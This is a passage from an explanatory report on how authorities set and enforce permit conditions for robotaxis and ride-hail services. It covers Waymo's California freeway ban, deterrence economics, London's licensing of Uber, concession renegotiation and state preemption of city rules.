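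The definition of an immobilization is narrow, though. It covers only a stop in a travel lane after which the car cannot continue driving itself and someone must retrieve or drive it, in person or remotely. It excludes a car that waits ten minutes at a dark signal and then drives on, and apparently also a car that gets advice from a remote assistant while the software continues to drive. Many of the 1,593 stops in December might therefore not have appeared in the new reports, since the cars finished their trips. A simpler measure, such as every unplanned stop in a lane that lasts more than two minutes, would have included them, but it would also count some stops that any careful driver would make.

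The rules also require companies to report hard braking during testing, defined as slowing by at least 3 meters per second at a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for half a second or more, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or higher. These reports could give early warning of a fault, because hard braking is far more common than crashes. But the duty ends with deployment.

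Even when companies must report data, the public may not see it. Waymo claimed confidentiality for data on its stoppages, much as ride-hail companies did for their trip data. It has some commercial reason to do so, since a competitor could use the data to learn where Waymo's software performs poorly. But the case for secrecy is weaker than it was for ride-hail trips, because a record of a stalled car need not include anything about the passenger, and the car stops in public, where it may delay an ambulance.

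Tesla avoided the reporting rules in another way. In 2025 it began carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area under an ordinary charter permit, the kind a limousine company holds. Tesla put an employee in the driver's seat to supervise its driving software, so the state treated the trips as rides with a human driver, and Tesla did not have to file the CPUC's autonomous vehicle reports. Waymo also holds a charter permit, but it needs the CPUC's driverless authorization as well.

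Tesla could fairly answer that a person was responsible for every trip, as in any other car with driver assistance. But nobody outside the company could tell from official records how often the employee had to take over. A benefits office could create the same gap if the rules covered only AI systems that answer the public directly, because it would have nothing to report even if a clerk read out an AI system's answers all day.

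### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped using freeways in May, which it described as voluntary, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Its recall report described more than a dozen construction-zone incidents. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

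On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. A video of the second incident spread widely. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on every freeway in the state, though the ban became public only on November 17.

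The DMV found that the freeway service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. That finding allowed the department to act without the usual 30 days' notice. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that similar incidents had occurred on May 18. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the same spokesman added that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The repetition was probably decisive, since Waymo had already told regulators about the fault and recalled the cars to correct it, and cars were still driving into closed lanes five months later.

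Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to return to the freeways. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company then paused freeway rides everywhere else, although the DMV has no authority outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The same software drives in all five, so a hazard a regulator identifies in one state is probably present in the others. Waymo would also have had a hard time explaining a serious crash in Arizona if it had kept driving on freeways there.

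On November 21, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported new recalls. Under the April rules, an open federal recall of the driving system is enough for the DMV to immediately suspend the permit for the affected cars. The department had used a milder measure than the rules allowed. Waymo's taxis continued to run on California's city streets, and the company could still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

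Cruise had lost its whole driverless service at once in 2023. With Waymo, the DMV was able to bar the cars from just the roads where it had found the problem, and it did so five days after the second incident. It might have acted much more slowly if its only choice had been to shut down the whole service, which was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025. The new power worked roughly as its supporters had hoped, although it came into use only after the cars had repeated the error.

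To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that this means proving the cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. The DMV announced no timetable, and the rules require only that it lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies.

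It would help if the DMV and Waymo agreed on how many lane closures new software must handle without an error. Suppose the old software drove into a closed lane once in every 1,000 closures. It would still have about a 5 percent chance of handling 3,000 in a row without an error, so the DMV would need to see a new version handle roughly 3,000 without an error before it could be 95 percent confident that the new version was better. Simulations and tests with a specialist in the car could supply many of these. Without an agreed number, Waymo cannot know how much evidence is enough, and the public cannot judge whether the DMV asked for too little.

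### How safe is safe enough?

Waymo's main defense is its overall record. By its own figures, its driverless cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles. According to the committee's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, just over half of them with passengers. A rule that kept cars with this record off the road altogether would probably lead to more injuries.

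The record does not disprove the DMV's finding, however. Waymo offered public freeway rides for only part of the past year, so the averages must come mostly from city streets. Even on freeways, a car could be safer than a human driver on almost every mile and still be dangerous to a road crew behind a line of cones. Waymo's claim about the average mile and the DMV's finding about one particular situation can therefore both be true.

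The general test for a permit has a similar problem. The DMV asks whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk", but the rules set no numerical threshold. In 2025 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority proposed issuing permits in stages, with numerical standards that companies would have to meet to advance. The DMV's April rules also adopted stages, but their numerical requirements are based on distance driven, not driving performance. A company could complete its 50,000 miles with a poor record, and the department would use its judgment to decide whether it advanced.

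The required mileage is also too low to reveal much about serious crashes. Suppose human drivers cause one injury crash per million miles and a company's software is ten times worse. In 50,000 miles of testing, the software would cause half a crash on average, and there is about a 61 percent chance it would cause none. A standard based on injuries would therefore pass such software more often than not. More common events, such as immobilizations, make a better test. If the limit were one immobilization per 5,000 miles, software that just met it would have about ten in the test, and software ten times worse would have about a hundred, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

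The DMV's open-ended test also has the advantage of letting it act on behavior that regulators did not foresee. A numerical standard written before October 2023 would not have covered dragging a pedestrian who was already under the car, but the department could still find the behavior unsafe and suspend the permit. Companies can also manipulate a numerical measure, as New York's ride-hail companies did when they locked drivers out of their apps to raise the utilization rate. A robotaxi company might similarly avoid difficult streets during its test miles, although the DMV limits this by requiring testing throughout the intended domain.

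Numerical standards would suit decisions the DMV can plan for, such as moving a company from one stage to the next or lifting a ban on freeway driving. The DMV would still need the unreasonable-risk test for failures that nobody has thought to count. San Francisco's proposal would also give companies a target they could check for themselves before they apply, which they lack now.

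## What makes an operator keep to the conditions?

A company that knows exactly what its permit demands may still find it cheaper to ignore the demand. Economists usually analyze this choice with a calculation from Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. A condition deters a company when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the condition

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scooter company saves $2 whenever it leaves a badly parked scooter alone instead of sending someone to move it. The city's fine is $100, and its inspectors catch one case in a hundred. Ignoring the rule costs the company an average of $1 in fines per scooter, so it gains an average of $1.

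| Chance of detection | Fine | Average fine per breach | Company's net gain per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $1 |
| 2% | $100 | $2 | $0 |
| 1% | $200 | $2 | $0 |
| 2% | $200 | $4 | –$2 |

Doubling the inspections has the same effect as doubling the fine, and either change alone only makes complying and violating cost the company the same. Raising the fine costs the city almost nothing, while more inspections mean more salaries, but a city with few inspectors would need very large fines. If inspectors caught only one case in a thousand, the fine for a scooter on a sidewalk would have to exceed $2,000, which few courts or city councils would accept.

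The calculation also depends on how likely the city is to impose the penalty. Suppose a breach earns a company $1 million a year, the city is certain to notice it, and losing the permit would cost the company $20 million. If the company sees only a 2 percent chance that the city would revoke the permit, the expected cost is $400,000, and the breach is still profitable. A $1.5 million deduction that the city would impose nine times out of ten has an expected cost of $1.35 million, so the company complies.

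### From a notice to revocation

The authority's mildest remedy is to notify the company of what is wrong and set a deadline for correcting it. A notice carries no penalty beyond the work of correction, and it is often enough when the failure was an oversight. If the problem returns, the authority can demand a corrective plan in which the company explains the cause, how it will fix the problem and by when. The plan does little good unless someone outside the company checks that the fix worked.

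American courts may refuse to enforce liquidated damages far above a reasonable estimate of the harm, so a city that catches one breach in a hundred can't simply multiply the amount by a hundred. To make sure it can collect, the city may require a bond, a sum that a bank or insurer guarantees and the city can draw on if the company fails to pay or perform.

Restricting a company to a smaller fleet or service area reduces its revenue for as long as the restriction lasts. A fleet cut has little effect, though, on a company that already has permission for more vehicles than it wants, as San Francisco's scooter companies did. A short renewal lets the company keep its whole business, but it must soon prove itself again, and meanwhile it will find it harder to sign a long lease or borrow for new equipment.

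Suspension stops the service but allows the company to return. Los Angeles suspended Uber's scooter subsidiary Jump when it withheld trip data. Revocation ends the permit. The authority then has nothing left to threaten the company with and may have to find another operator.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained why an authority needs the whole range of sanctions. They pictured the sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and loss of the license at the tip. An authority that can only revoke a license will hesitate, because revocation also hurts customers and workers, and companies can predict the hesitation. With intermediate sanctions, a company that ignores a warning faces a fine that the authority would plausibly impose, then a restriction, and so on up to revocation, which no longer seems unthinkable. Companies also take persuasion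 more seriously when they can see which sanctions may follow.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start with persuasion because many companies comply when asked. Punishing those companies from the start wastes money and can make them hostile. The regulator moves to tougher measures when a company resists and eases off when it reforms.

The approach has two weaknesses. Some failures are too dangerous for a gradual response, so an authority also needs the power to skip steps, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did when it barred Waymo from freeways without the usual notice. An authority may also keep using mild measures indefinitely, because issuing another warning is easier than moving to the next step. London's dealings with Uber show how a regulator can move up and down the steps over several years.

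### London and Uber

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licenses companies that take bookings for private hire cars. By law, it must license any applicant that is "fit and proper", but it can add conditions or grant the license for less than the default five years.

TfL gave Uber a five-year license in 2012. In 2017 it granted a four-month license while it investigated several concerns, then refused a new license that September. EMTA's *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited* (2017) reproduces TfL's grounds, which covered how Uber reported serious crimes and how it obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks. TfL also objected to Uber's explanation of Greyball, software that could keep officials from seeing the real app. Such software reduces the chance of detection, the first part of the deterrence calculation, because an inspector who sees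 a false version of the service cannot detect a breach. Engadget reported that Uber said it had never used Greyball in the United Kingdom.

Uber started an online petition against the decision. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, replied that providing an innovative service "is not an excuse for not following the rules" (Mayor of London, *Mayor responds to Uber petition*, 2017). Uber appealed and kept operating, which the law allows until the appeal is over.

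Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented TfL, reports in *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018) that Uber at first suggested TfL had "caved in" to special interests. By the hearing in June 2018, Uber accepted that TfL's refusal to license it had been justified and relied on the changes it had made since. These included round-the-clock telephone support, better reporting of crimes and limits on drivers' hours, according to ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London*. The Chief Magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, granted a 15-month licence and ordered Uber to pay TfL's costs. The conditions included regular reports from an independent assurance procedure, three non-executive directors, and a month's notice of major changes to the business.

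A group of taxi drivers then argued in the High Court that Arbuthnot had invented a probationary license that the law does not recognize. Burnett and Supperstone (2019) rejected the argument in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court*. They held that a court may not license a company in the hope that it will become fit, but that Arbuthnot had found Uber fit at the time of the hearing and was free to choose a shorter term.

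When the 15 months ended, TfL granted two more months with additional conditions, and in November 2019 it refused Uber a license again. A change to Uber's systems had let people upload their own photographs to other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers as if they were the booked driver. All of these trips were uninsured, and TfL had previously revoked the license of one of the impostors (TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019)). Cognizant, a consultancy that TfL hired, also found that Uber's management of software changes fell below the standard TfL expected. An AI service could fail in the same way, because an update that nobody tested properly may change how it behaves.

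Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) describes the fraud, in which 24 people used other drivers' accounts for 14,788 trips between August 2018 and January 2019. Uber dismissed the first driver in November 2018 and believed a software fix had solved the problem. It needed four audits to find all 24, and its board did not learn of the fraud until late March 2019. In May, Uber gave TfL the impression that the problem was over while its staff were still investigating. The judge, Tanweer Ikram, attributed this to "misplaced optimism rather than an attempt to mislead."

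Ikram had to decide whether Uber was fit in September 2020, regardless of whether it had been fit ten months earlier. By then, Uber's staff checked each driver's document at least four times, and the company suspended drivers as soon as it suspected fraud. Its head of engineering personally reviewed the analysis of any serious fault, and two consultancies, one working for TfL, judged that Uber had closed the gaps in its software controls. Regulatory breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020, but that comparison overstates the improvement because the later quarter coincided with the first pandemic lockdown, when Londoners traveled far less.

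Ikram wrote that the legal test did not require perfection and granted Uber an 18-month license. The license carried 21 conditions, according to JURIST's *Uber wins court challenge to continue operating in London* (2020), and Uber had to pay £374,770 toward TfL's costs. TfL itself then granted Uber a 30-month license in March 2022 (Engadget's *Uber secures 30-month London taxi license* (2022)) and another in 2024 that runs until March 2027 (TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator’s licence until March 2027* (2024)).

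In its *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019), TfL credits its 2017 refusal with improving Uber's culture and governance. The court record gives this some support. The chair of Uber's London board conceded that TfL's consultancy report had sped up some changes and that others were reactions to the regulator. But Uber had begun its program to eliminate breaches in February 2019, before the second refusal, and Ikram concluded that the company had acted both on its own initiative and under pressure.

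The short license did not prevent the photo fraud, which began within about two months of the first court's decision. Local Government Lawyer's *Uber and the fit and proper person test* stresses Uber's "catalogue of breaches" during what was supposed to be a probationary period. But the short term did force an early review, since a five-year license from June 2018 would not have come up for renewal until 2023.

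The appeal rules reduced Uber's penalty. Because the court considered only whether the company was fit on the day of the hearing, Uber could repair its systems after TfL caught the failure, and it never had to stop operating. Each refusal led to legal fees, lost management time and some damage to its reputation, but Uber kept its London business. Uber also has a reasonable case, because licenses exist to protect passengers, and closing a company that has become safe would punish its 45,000 drivers and 3 million customers for the company's past. Fines could penalize past breaches without closing the company. TfL did prosecute Uber over uninsured drivers in 2019, and a court convicted the company of two offenses, though 12 drivers had lacked the necessary insurance.

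In August 2026, TfL licensed cars that run on software from the British company Wayve to carry Uber passengers under human supervision (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). If those trips begin this year as planned, TfL will have some record of them when it next considers Uber's license.

### What changes after the award

London can license Uber and its rivals at the same time, but a concession often allows only one company. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether competition can discipline that company.

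Harold Demsetz proposed a solution in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). In a natural monopoly, one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two, so governments usually let one company operate and had a regulator control its prices. Demsetz observed that many companies can compete for the right to be the only supplier. If they bid the price they will charge customers and the lowest bid wins, the price should end up close to cost. For example, if a ride costs $4 to provide and the bids are $7, $5 and $4.20, riders pay $4.20 without a regulator setting the price. Demsetz deliberately set aside complications such as long-lasting equipment and uncertainty about the future.

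Crocker and Masten (1996) trace much of the modern economics of contracts to the replies by Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg. Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, argued that economists were wrong to hold regulation in contempt, because the market alternative works badly in some industries. Costs and technology change during a long contract, so the parties have to adjust its terms after the rival bidders have gone. The city must then negotiate with a company that owns the equipment, employs the trained staff and knows the true costs.

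Holding a new competition at the end of the term may not restore the balance. Suppose every company needs $3 per ride for running costs and $1 to pay for equipment. A newcomer can't bid less than $4 without losing money. The incumbent has already paid for its equipment, so it can bid $3.95, win, and keep 95 cents per ride above its running costs. The city could avoid this by owning the equipment or making the incumbent sell it to the winner, but a sale requires the two sides to agree on the equipment's value, and the incumbent's experience is harder to transfer.

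Williamson's example was cable television in Oakland, where the winning company offered a low price, ran into delays and higher costs, and persuaded the city to relax the terms. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* describes how London Underground held a competition for a thirty-year contract to run its electricity network without having Oakland's problems. The risk Williamson described is therefore serious, but careful buyers can sometimes avoid it.

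In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny examined a different weakness, using prisons as their main example. They considered services whose quality a contract cannot fully specify. Whoever runs such a service can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs, which may harm quality. A private contractor keeps the savings from any cut that the contract doesn't forbid, so it makes too many cuts. To be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and in their model each side gets half of the gain.

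Suppose a contractor can save $100,000 by hiring less experienced staff, but that doing so would cause $150,000 of harm to the people it serves. It makes the cut, although society loses $50,000. It also won't spend $60,000 on an improvement worth $100,000 to the public if it would receive only $50,000 for it. A public manager is less likely to make the harmful cut because it needs approval, but has even less to gain from the improvement. In this economic model, public provision is therefore better when hidden cuts do great harm and new ideas matter little, and private provision is better in the opposite case. A company running a benefits assistant might make such a cut by switching to a cheaper AI model that still passes the test questions in the contract.

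### How often governments reopen concessions

Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, gave evidence for Williamson's concern. Guasch, then at the World Bank, compiled data on more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. He counted a renegotiation only when the parties significantly changed something like prices, investment or service standards in a way the contract had not provided for, so scheduled price reviews did not count.

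The parties renegotiated 30 percent of the contracts. Excluding telecommunications, where governments had mostly sold the companies outright, the rate was 41.5 percent. It was 55 percent in transport and 74 percent in water and sanitation. The contracts were meant to last 15 to 30 years, but renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award. New York and CityBridge also reopened their deal after about two years.

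Operators asked for 61 percent of the renegotiations, governments asked for 26 percent, and the two asked jointly for the rest. The results mostly favored the operator. Prices rose in 62 percent of the cases and fell in 19 percent, and in 69 percent the operator got more time to make its promised investments.

Some kinds of contract lasted much better than others:

| Lower rate of renegotiation | Share renegotiated | Higher rate of renegotiation | Share renegotiated |
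|---|---|---|---|
| A regulatory agency existed | 17% | No agency existed | 61% |
| Contract set performance indicators | 18% | Contract set investment requirements | 70% |
| Highest fee to the government won | 11% | Lowest price to customers won | 60% |
| Direct negotiation with one company | 8% | Competitive bidding | 46% |

The last row, which leaves out telecommunications, may not be an argument against competition. Guasch's explanation is that a company that negotiates alone gets generous terms at the start and has less reason to ask for more. The difference between performance and investment conditions is encouraging for cities that write permits around measured results. But these simple comparisons don't account for other differences between the contracts. Telecommunications and energy had low rates, which Guasch partly attributed to competition, so a feature that was common in those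 sectors would look effective even if it did nothing.

Governments break their promises as well. Guasch describes mayors who cut prices before an election, after the company has paid for pipes it cannot take away. Investors expect this and demand higher returns. Guasch estimates that the risk adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the cost of capital, and that a 5-point increase would require raising prices by about 20 percent. A city that changes its conditions arbitrarily therefore makes the service more expensive for its residents.

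Later work confirms that renegotiation is common, but it is less clear that companies are usually to blame. Guasch, Benitez and colleagues (2014), in *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts*, updated the Latin American figures and found that the share of contracts renegotiated had risen to 68 percent, with the first change coming after about a year. The book chapter *Renegotiations* (2014) reports that 47 of 50 concessions in Chile had been renegotiated by 2006. Sarmento and Renneboog (2017), in *Renegotiating Public-Private Partnerships*, studied 254 renegotiations in Portugal and found evidence that companies had bid opportunistically, expecting to improve the terms later.

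The Global Infrastructure Hub, which advises governments on infrastructure, found a lower rate in a worldwide sample. The parties had renegotiated 48 of 146 projects, or 33 percent. Many of the projects were still young, and the Hub calculated that 45 percent of contracts had changed by their tenth year. Companies and governments asked for changes equally often, and prices rose in 13 cases and fell in 10. These results are much more balanced than Guasch's. The samples cover different regions and decades, so the difference may reflect better contracts, stronger governments or a different mix of projects.

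Some contract changes also make sense for everyone. Global Infrastructure Hub's *PPP contract management* describes an airport in Jordan where traffic exceeded the forecast and the parties agreed to build the second phase early. A 2006 waste contract in England let the company burn rubbish to keep it out of landfill, which later conflicted with the government's recycling targets. A ban on renegotiation would have locked both authorities into outdated plans.

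### Where enforcement weakens

The biggest practical problem is reliance on a single provider. Guasch and colleagues found that Latin American governments had canceled about 5 percent of their concessions and renegotiated 68 percent. Governments could have refused an operator's request to renegotiate and let it decide whether to leave, but they seldom did, and operators learned to expect this. A second provider makes refusal easier because it can take over some of the service. It also means more contracts to supervise, which is partly why some American cities prefer a single scooter company.

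Popularity protects a company in much the same way. After the 2017 refusal in London, Arbuthnot criticized Uber for having "tried to whip up public outcry" instead of accepting blame, according to HuffPost UK's *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London*. TfL still refused the license twice. The rule that let Uber operate during its appeals weakened the penalty, but it probably also made the penalty easier for TfL to impose, since passengers didn't lose their rides on the day of the decision.

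Thin staffing makes breaches less likely to be detected and leaves the authority outmatched in negotiations. The Global Infrastructure Hub warns that a government typically assembles lawyers and financial experts to award a contract, then has no comparable team when the company asks for changes a few years later. London dealt with this by hiring outside consultants to examine Uber's systems, and the courts made Uber pay TfL's costs of the appeals. A city could similarly use a permit to require the company to pay for an independent inspection after a serious breach.

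Finally, a company can leave, which limits how large a fine can usefully be. Suppose an operator expects to earn $300,000 during the rest of its permit and the city fines it $500,000. If it pays and stays, it loses $200,000. If it closes its local subsidiary, and the city can't collect from the parent company, it loses nothing. With a $400,000 bond, leaving would cost the operator $400,000, so it would do better to pay the fine and stay. Guasch recommended bonds of significant value, and much larger ones where a bid looked too low to be realistic. But a large bond also keeps out small companies, and with fewer bidders the city is more likely to end up depending on a single company.

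## Who has the legal power to set the conditions?

An authority can penalize violations of a condition only if it had the legal power to set that condition. San Francisco can fine Lime when a rider leaves a scooter across a sidewalk, but it cannot license Waymo's cars. Although both companies run private vehicles on city streets, state law treats them differently.

Preemption is the rule that a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. A legislature can preempt local rules expressly, as Texas did in 2017 when it barred its cities from imposing a "franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles. Even without an express ban, courts strike down local rules that conflict with a higher law, such as a city ban on something the state has licensed. They may also find that the higher government has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for local rules.

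California's constitution lets cities make rules that do not conflict with the state's general laws, but bars them from regulating matters that the legislature has given to the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The legislature put the Department of Motor Vehicles in charge of how robotaxis drive and the CPUC in charge of their passenger service. By contrast, the state's vehicle code expressly lets cities regulate scooter parking and registration. As a result, California cities can neither permit robotaxi companies nor set operating requirements for them unless state law changes, according to the Los Angeles Department of Transportation's memorandum to the city council, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

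### San Francisco's lawsuit

After the CPUC approved Waymo's paid driverless service in August 2023, San Francisco applied for a rehearing. The city and its county transportation authority then challenged the commission in the state Court of Appeal, which ruled for the commission on January 14, 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*.

The judges decided whether the CPUC had misused its own power, according to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The state constitution created the CPUC, so courts give its findings a "strong presumption" of correctness and overturn them only if no reasonable person could have reached them. People sometimes describe the case more broadly, as a ruling that cities may not regulate robotaxis.

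San Francisco argued that the CPUC had looked only at the safety of passengers and ignored everyone else on the street. The court found that focus reasonable because the DMV was responsible for road safety and knew far more about it. The city also objected that the CPUC had used an advice letter, a fairly quick written procedure, for a highly controversial permit. The court replied that the CPUC could choose its own procedures and had announced this one in its 2020 decision on robotaxis.

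In its third argument, the city cited a figure suggesting that robotaxis crashed more often than average human drivers. The judges rejected the figure as an extrapolation from limited data that ignored factors such as whether the human drivers were in rural areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025). They accepted that Waymo had broken some traffic laws, but the commission denies permits only for "repeated or egregious violations".

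Timing probably hurt San Francisco as much as the evidence did. Nobody had challenged the 2020 decision, so the court saw no reason for the commission to revisit its general policy when it considered Waymo's application. But in 2020 no company was running a driverless taxi service in the city, so San Francisco would have had to contest the rules before experiencing the problems.

### Los Angeles and San Diego try the commission

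The Los Angeles transport department had a similar experience with Waymo's 2024 expansion. It asked for a rehearing, citing incidents in San Francisco and a federal investigation. The California Public Utilities Commission refused because an applicant must show a legal error and may not use a rehearing to reargue settled issues.

San Diego's public transit agency protested a later Waymo expansion, objecting to the risk of stalled cars and the effect on taxis, which the agency regulates. Its taxi committee added that taxis face more local oversight than app-based services, and that driverless cars would widen the gap and put drivers out of work. The agency's protest failed in August 2026. The California Public Utilities Commission's staff treated both protests as attempts to reopen the 2020 decision and referred local control to a general rulemaking on robotaxis, numbered 25-08-013.

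The staff had little choice, since they can't overrule the commission's policy when they process one company's paperwork. A permit hearing is therefore the wrong place for cities to object to the rules, even when the permit brings the cars to their streets. A city that wants a different division of power has to take part in the general rulemaking or persuade the legislature.

San Diego appealed to the legislature on September 14, when its city council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The resolution also backed protections for workers and a bill in Congress on emergency coordination by driverless car companies (KOGO News, *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?*, 2026). It is not binding outside the city government. Local transport officials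 repeated the demand in November, after the state's freeway ban on Waymo and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

### What the legislature was willing to give

State senator Dave Cortese, a Democrat from San Jose, introduced SB 915 in January 2024 to restore local control. The bill would have let cities with more than 250,000 people pass their own robotaxi ordinances. San Francisco's government supported it, as did the Teamsters (2024), the union that represents many professional drivers. Cortese withdrew the bill later in the session.

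His next attempt, SB 1246, left the permits with the state and tried to make companies deal with stalled cars. According to the Los Angeles City Council (2026), the April version would have required one remote operator for every three cars in service, or about 167 operators on duty for a fleet of 500. A technician would have had to reach the scene within 10 minutes of an accident or a request from emergency crews, and the company would have had to move a drivable car out of the way within 5 minutes.

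The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that these were rigid mandates rather than performance standards. The objection is fair for the staffing ratio, which would have required the same number of operators however rarely the cars needed help. It is much weaker for the clearance deadline, which requires a measurable result, as cities already do of scooter companies.

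Lawmakers amended the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. Conklin (2026) wrote that August for California's league of cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, that the bill requires companies to warn local governments of systemwide failures, provide a contact at the scene, and ensure first responders can have a car disabled. During the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco, people had to move more than 60 stalled cars, and first responders did so in two cases.

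The law also allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and the duties to provide operator support begin in 2028 (IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026)). A car that holds up a fire engine for 25 minutes would not trigger this penalty, although that is a very long time in a fire. Cities can now penalize this one kind of failure, but they still have no say over whether the cars operate.

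### Minneapolis and Portland

Cities elsewhere have tried to write rules before their states stop them. Pickar (2026) reported in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* that more than 16 states had passed driverless-vehicle laws that preempt city rules. None of the 12 American cities with robotaxi service in July 2026 had the power to regulate it.

In October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance that would have required a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hail car. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, calling it a back-door ban on companies like Waymo. Supporters, who argued that the ordinance would protect thousands of drivers' jobs, got seven of the nine votes they needed to override the veto on October 15, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). They promised to try again.

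Frey had a point, because much of a robotaxi's commercial appeal is that the company does not pay a driver, and a monitor in every car restores most of that cost. If the aim was safety, the council could have required a monitor for the first months or until a company met a crash standard, much as California does for testing. A permanent requirement makes more sense as a way to protect jobs. That is a legitimate aim for a council, but the council could also pursue it by charging a fee.

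In July 2026, the public works committee of Portland, Oregon, discussed updating the city's 2018 rules for driverless vehicles. The ideas included fleet caps, limits on where cars may load, required data sharing, per-mile fees and money to retrain displaced drivers. One councilor, Sameer Kanal, wanted the city code to require a human driver in every vehicle. The committee planned to take its proposal to the full council in the fall.

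Committee members widely agreed that Portland should finish its rules before the state legislature met in 2027. House Bill 4085, which would have opened Oregon to driverless services, had failed in the last session, and they expected another such bill. Acting first gives the city no legal protection, because a state law can override an ordinance already in force. It may still help politically, since legislators might hesitate to cancel rules that are already working.

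### One set of rules or many

Waymo's service area around Los Angeles shows why companies fear local rules. In September 2025 it covered about 120 square miles, including Beverly Hills, Culver City, Inglewood, Santa Monica and much of the city of Los Angeles. A ride from Santa Monica to Beverly Hills crosses Los Angeles. If one city banned driverless cars after midnight and another capped the fleet, the company would have to plan each trip around borders that passengers hardly notice. Few of these cities could afford experts to evaluate driving software, and repeating the evaluation in each city would add little.

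Local control can also protect existing businesses from competition. San Diego's transit agency, which regulates taxis, opposed Waymo partly to protect them. Groups of blind people, who would benefit from the service, supported Waymo's expansion. If a city could refuse the service outright, some residents would lose it because others feared for their jobs.

Cities answer that they are responsible for the streets but lack the information to manage them. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation notifies Waymo of road closures and special events and asks it to keep its cars away. Waymo acknowledges the notices, but the department cannot confirm that the company fully complies. The department had also asked robotaxi operators for trip records in the format it uses for scooters and taxis, but they have no duty to provide them. The 2028 Olympics will make this more urgent because many venues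 will have security perimeters. The state has also sometimes been slow, since the DMV could not impose anything milder than a suspension until 2026.

State and city control suit different conditions. A single expert agency should judge whether a car's software recognizes a line of traffic cones, because that question is the same in every city. Which streets to close for a marathon and where cars may wait for passengers vary by city. The state could keep control of the technical questions and leave these local decisions to cities, provided that cities publish their rules in a common digital format that every company's software can read. This would remove much of the patchwork problem, but it wouldn't satisfy people who want their city to be able to refuse the service.

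### Britain's local consent

Britain lets local authorities block some self-driving passenger services. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the national government decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. A company that wants to carry passengers can apply to a national authority for a separate permit, which exempts the service from ordinary taxi, private hire and bus law. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire car, the permit also requires consent from the local body that licenses taxis. In London that is Transport for London, which twice refused Uber a license. Services that resemble buses need consent in areas where a public body controls the bus network through franchises.

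The act therefore separates driving from passenger service, as California does, but lets the local authority veto passenger service. The drawback is the patchwork that Waymo warns about. Greater Manchester's ten councils have traditionally licensed taxis separately, so a service covering the whole area could need ten consents. The government announced in 2025 that it would bring the permits forward to spring 2026, so there is little experience yet of how often councils refuse. But the rule does force a company to negotiate with local authorities before it starts, which no California city can require for its streets.

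### The city as owner of an airport

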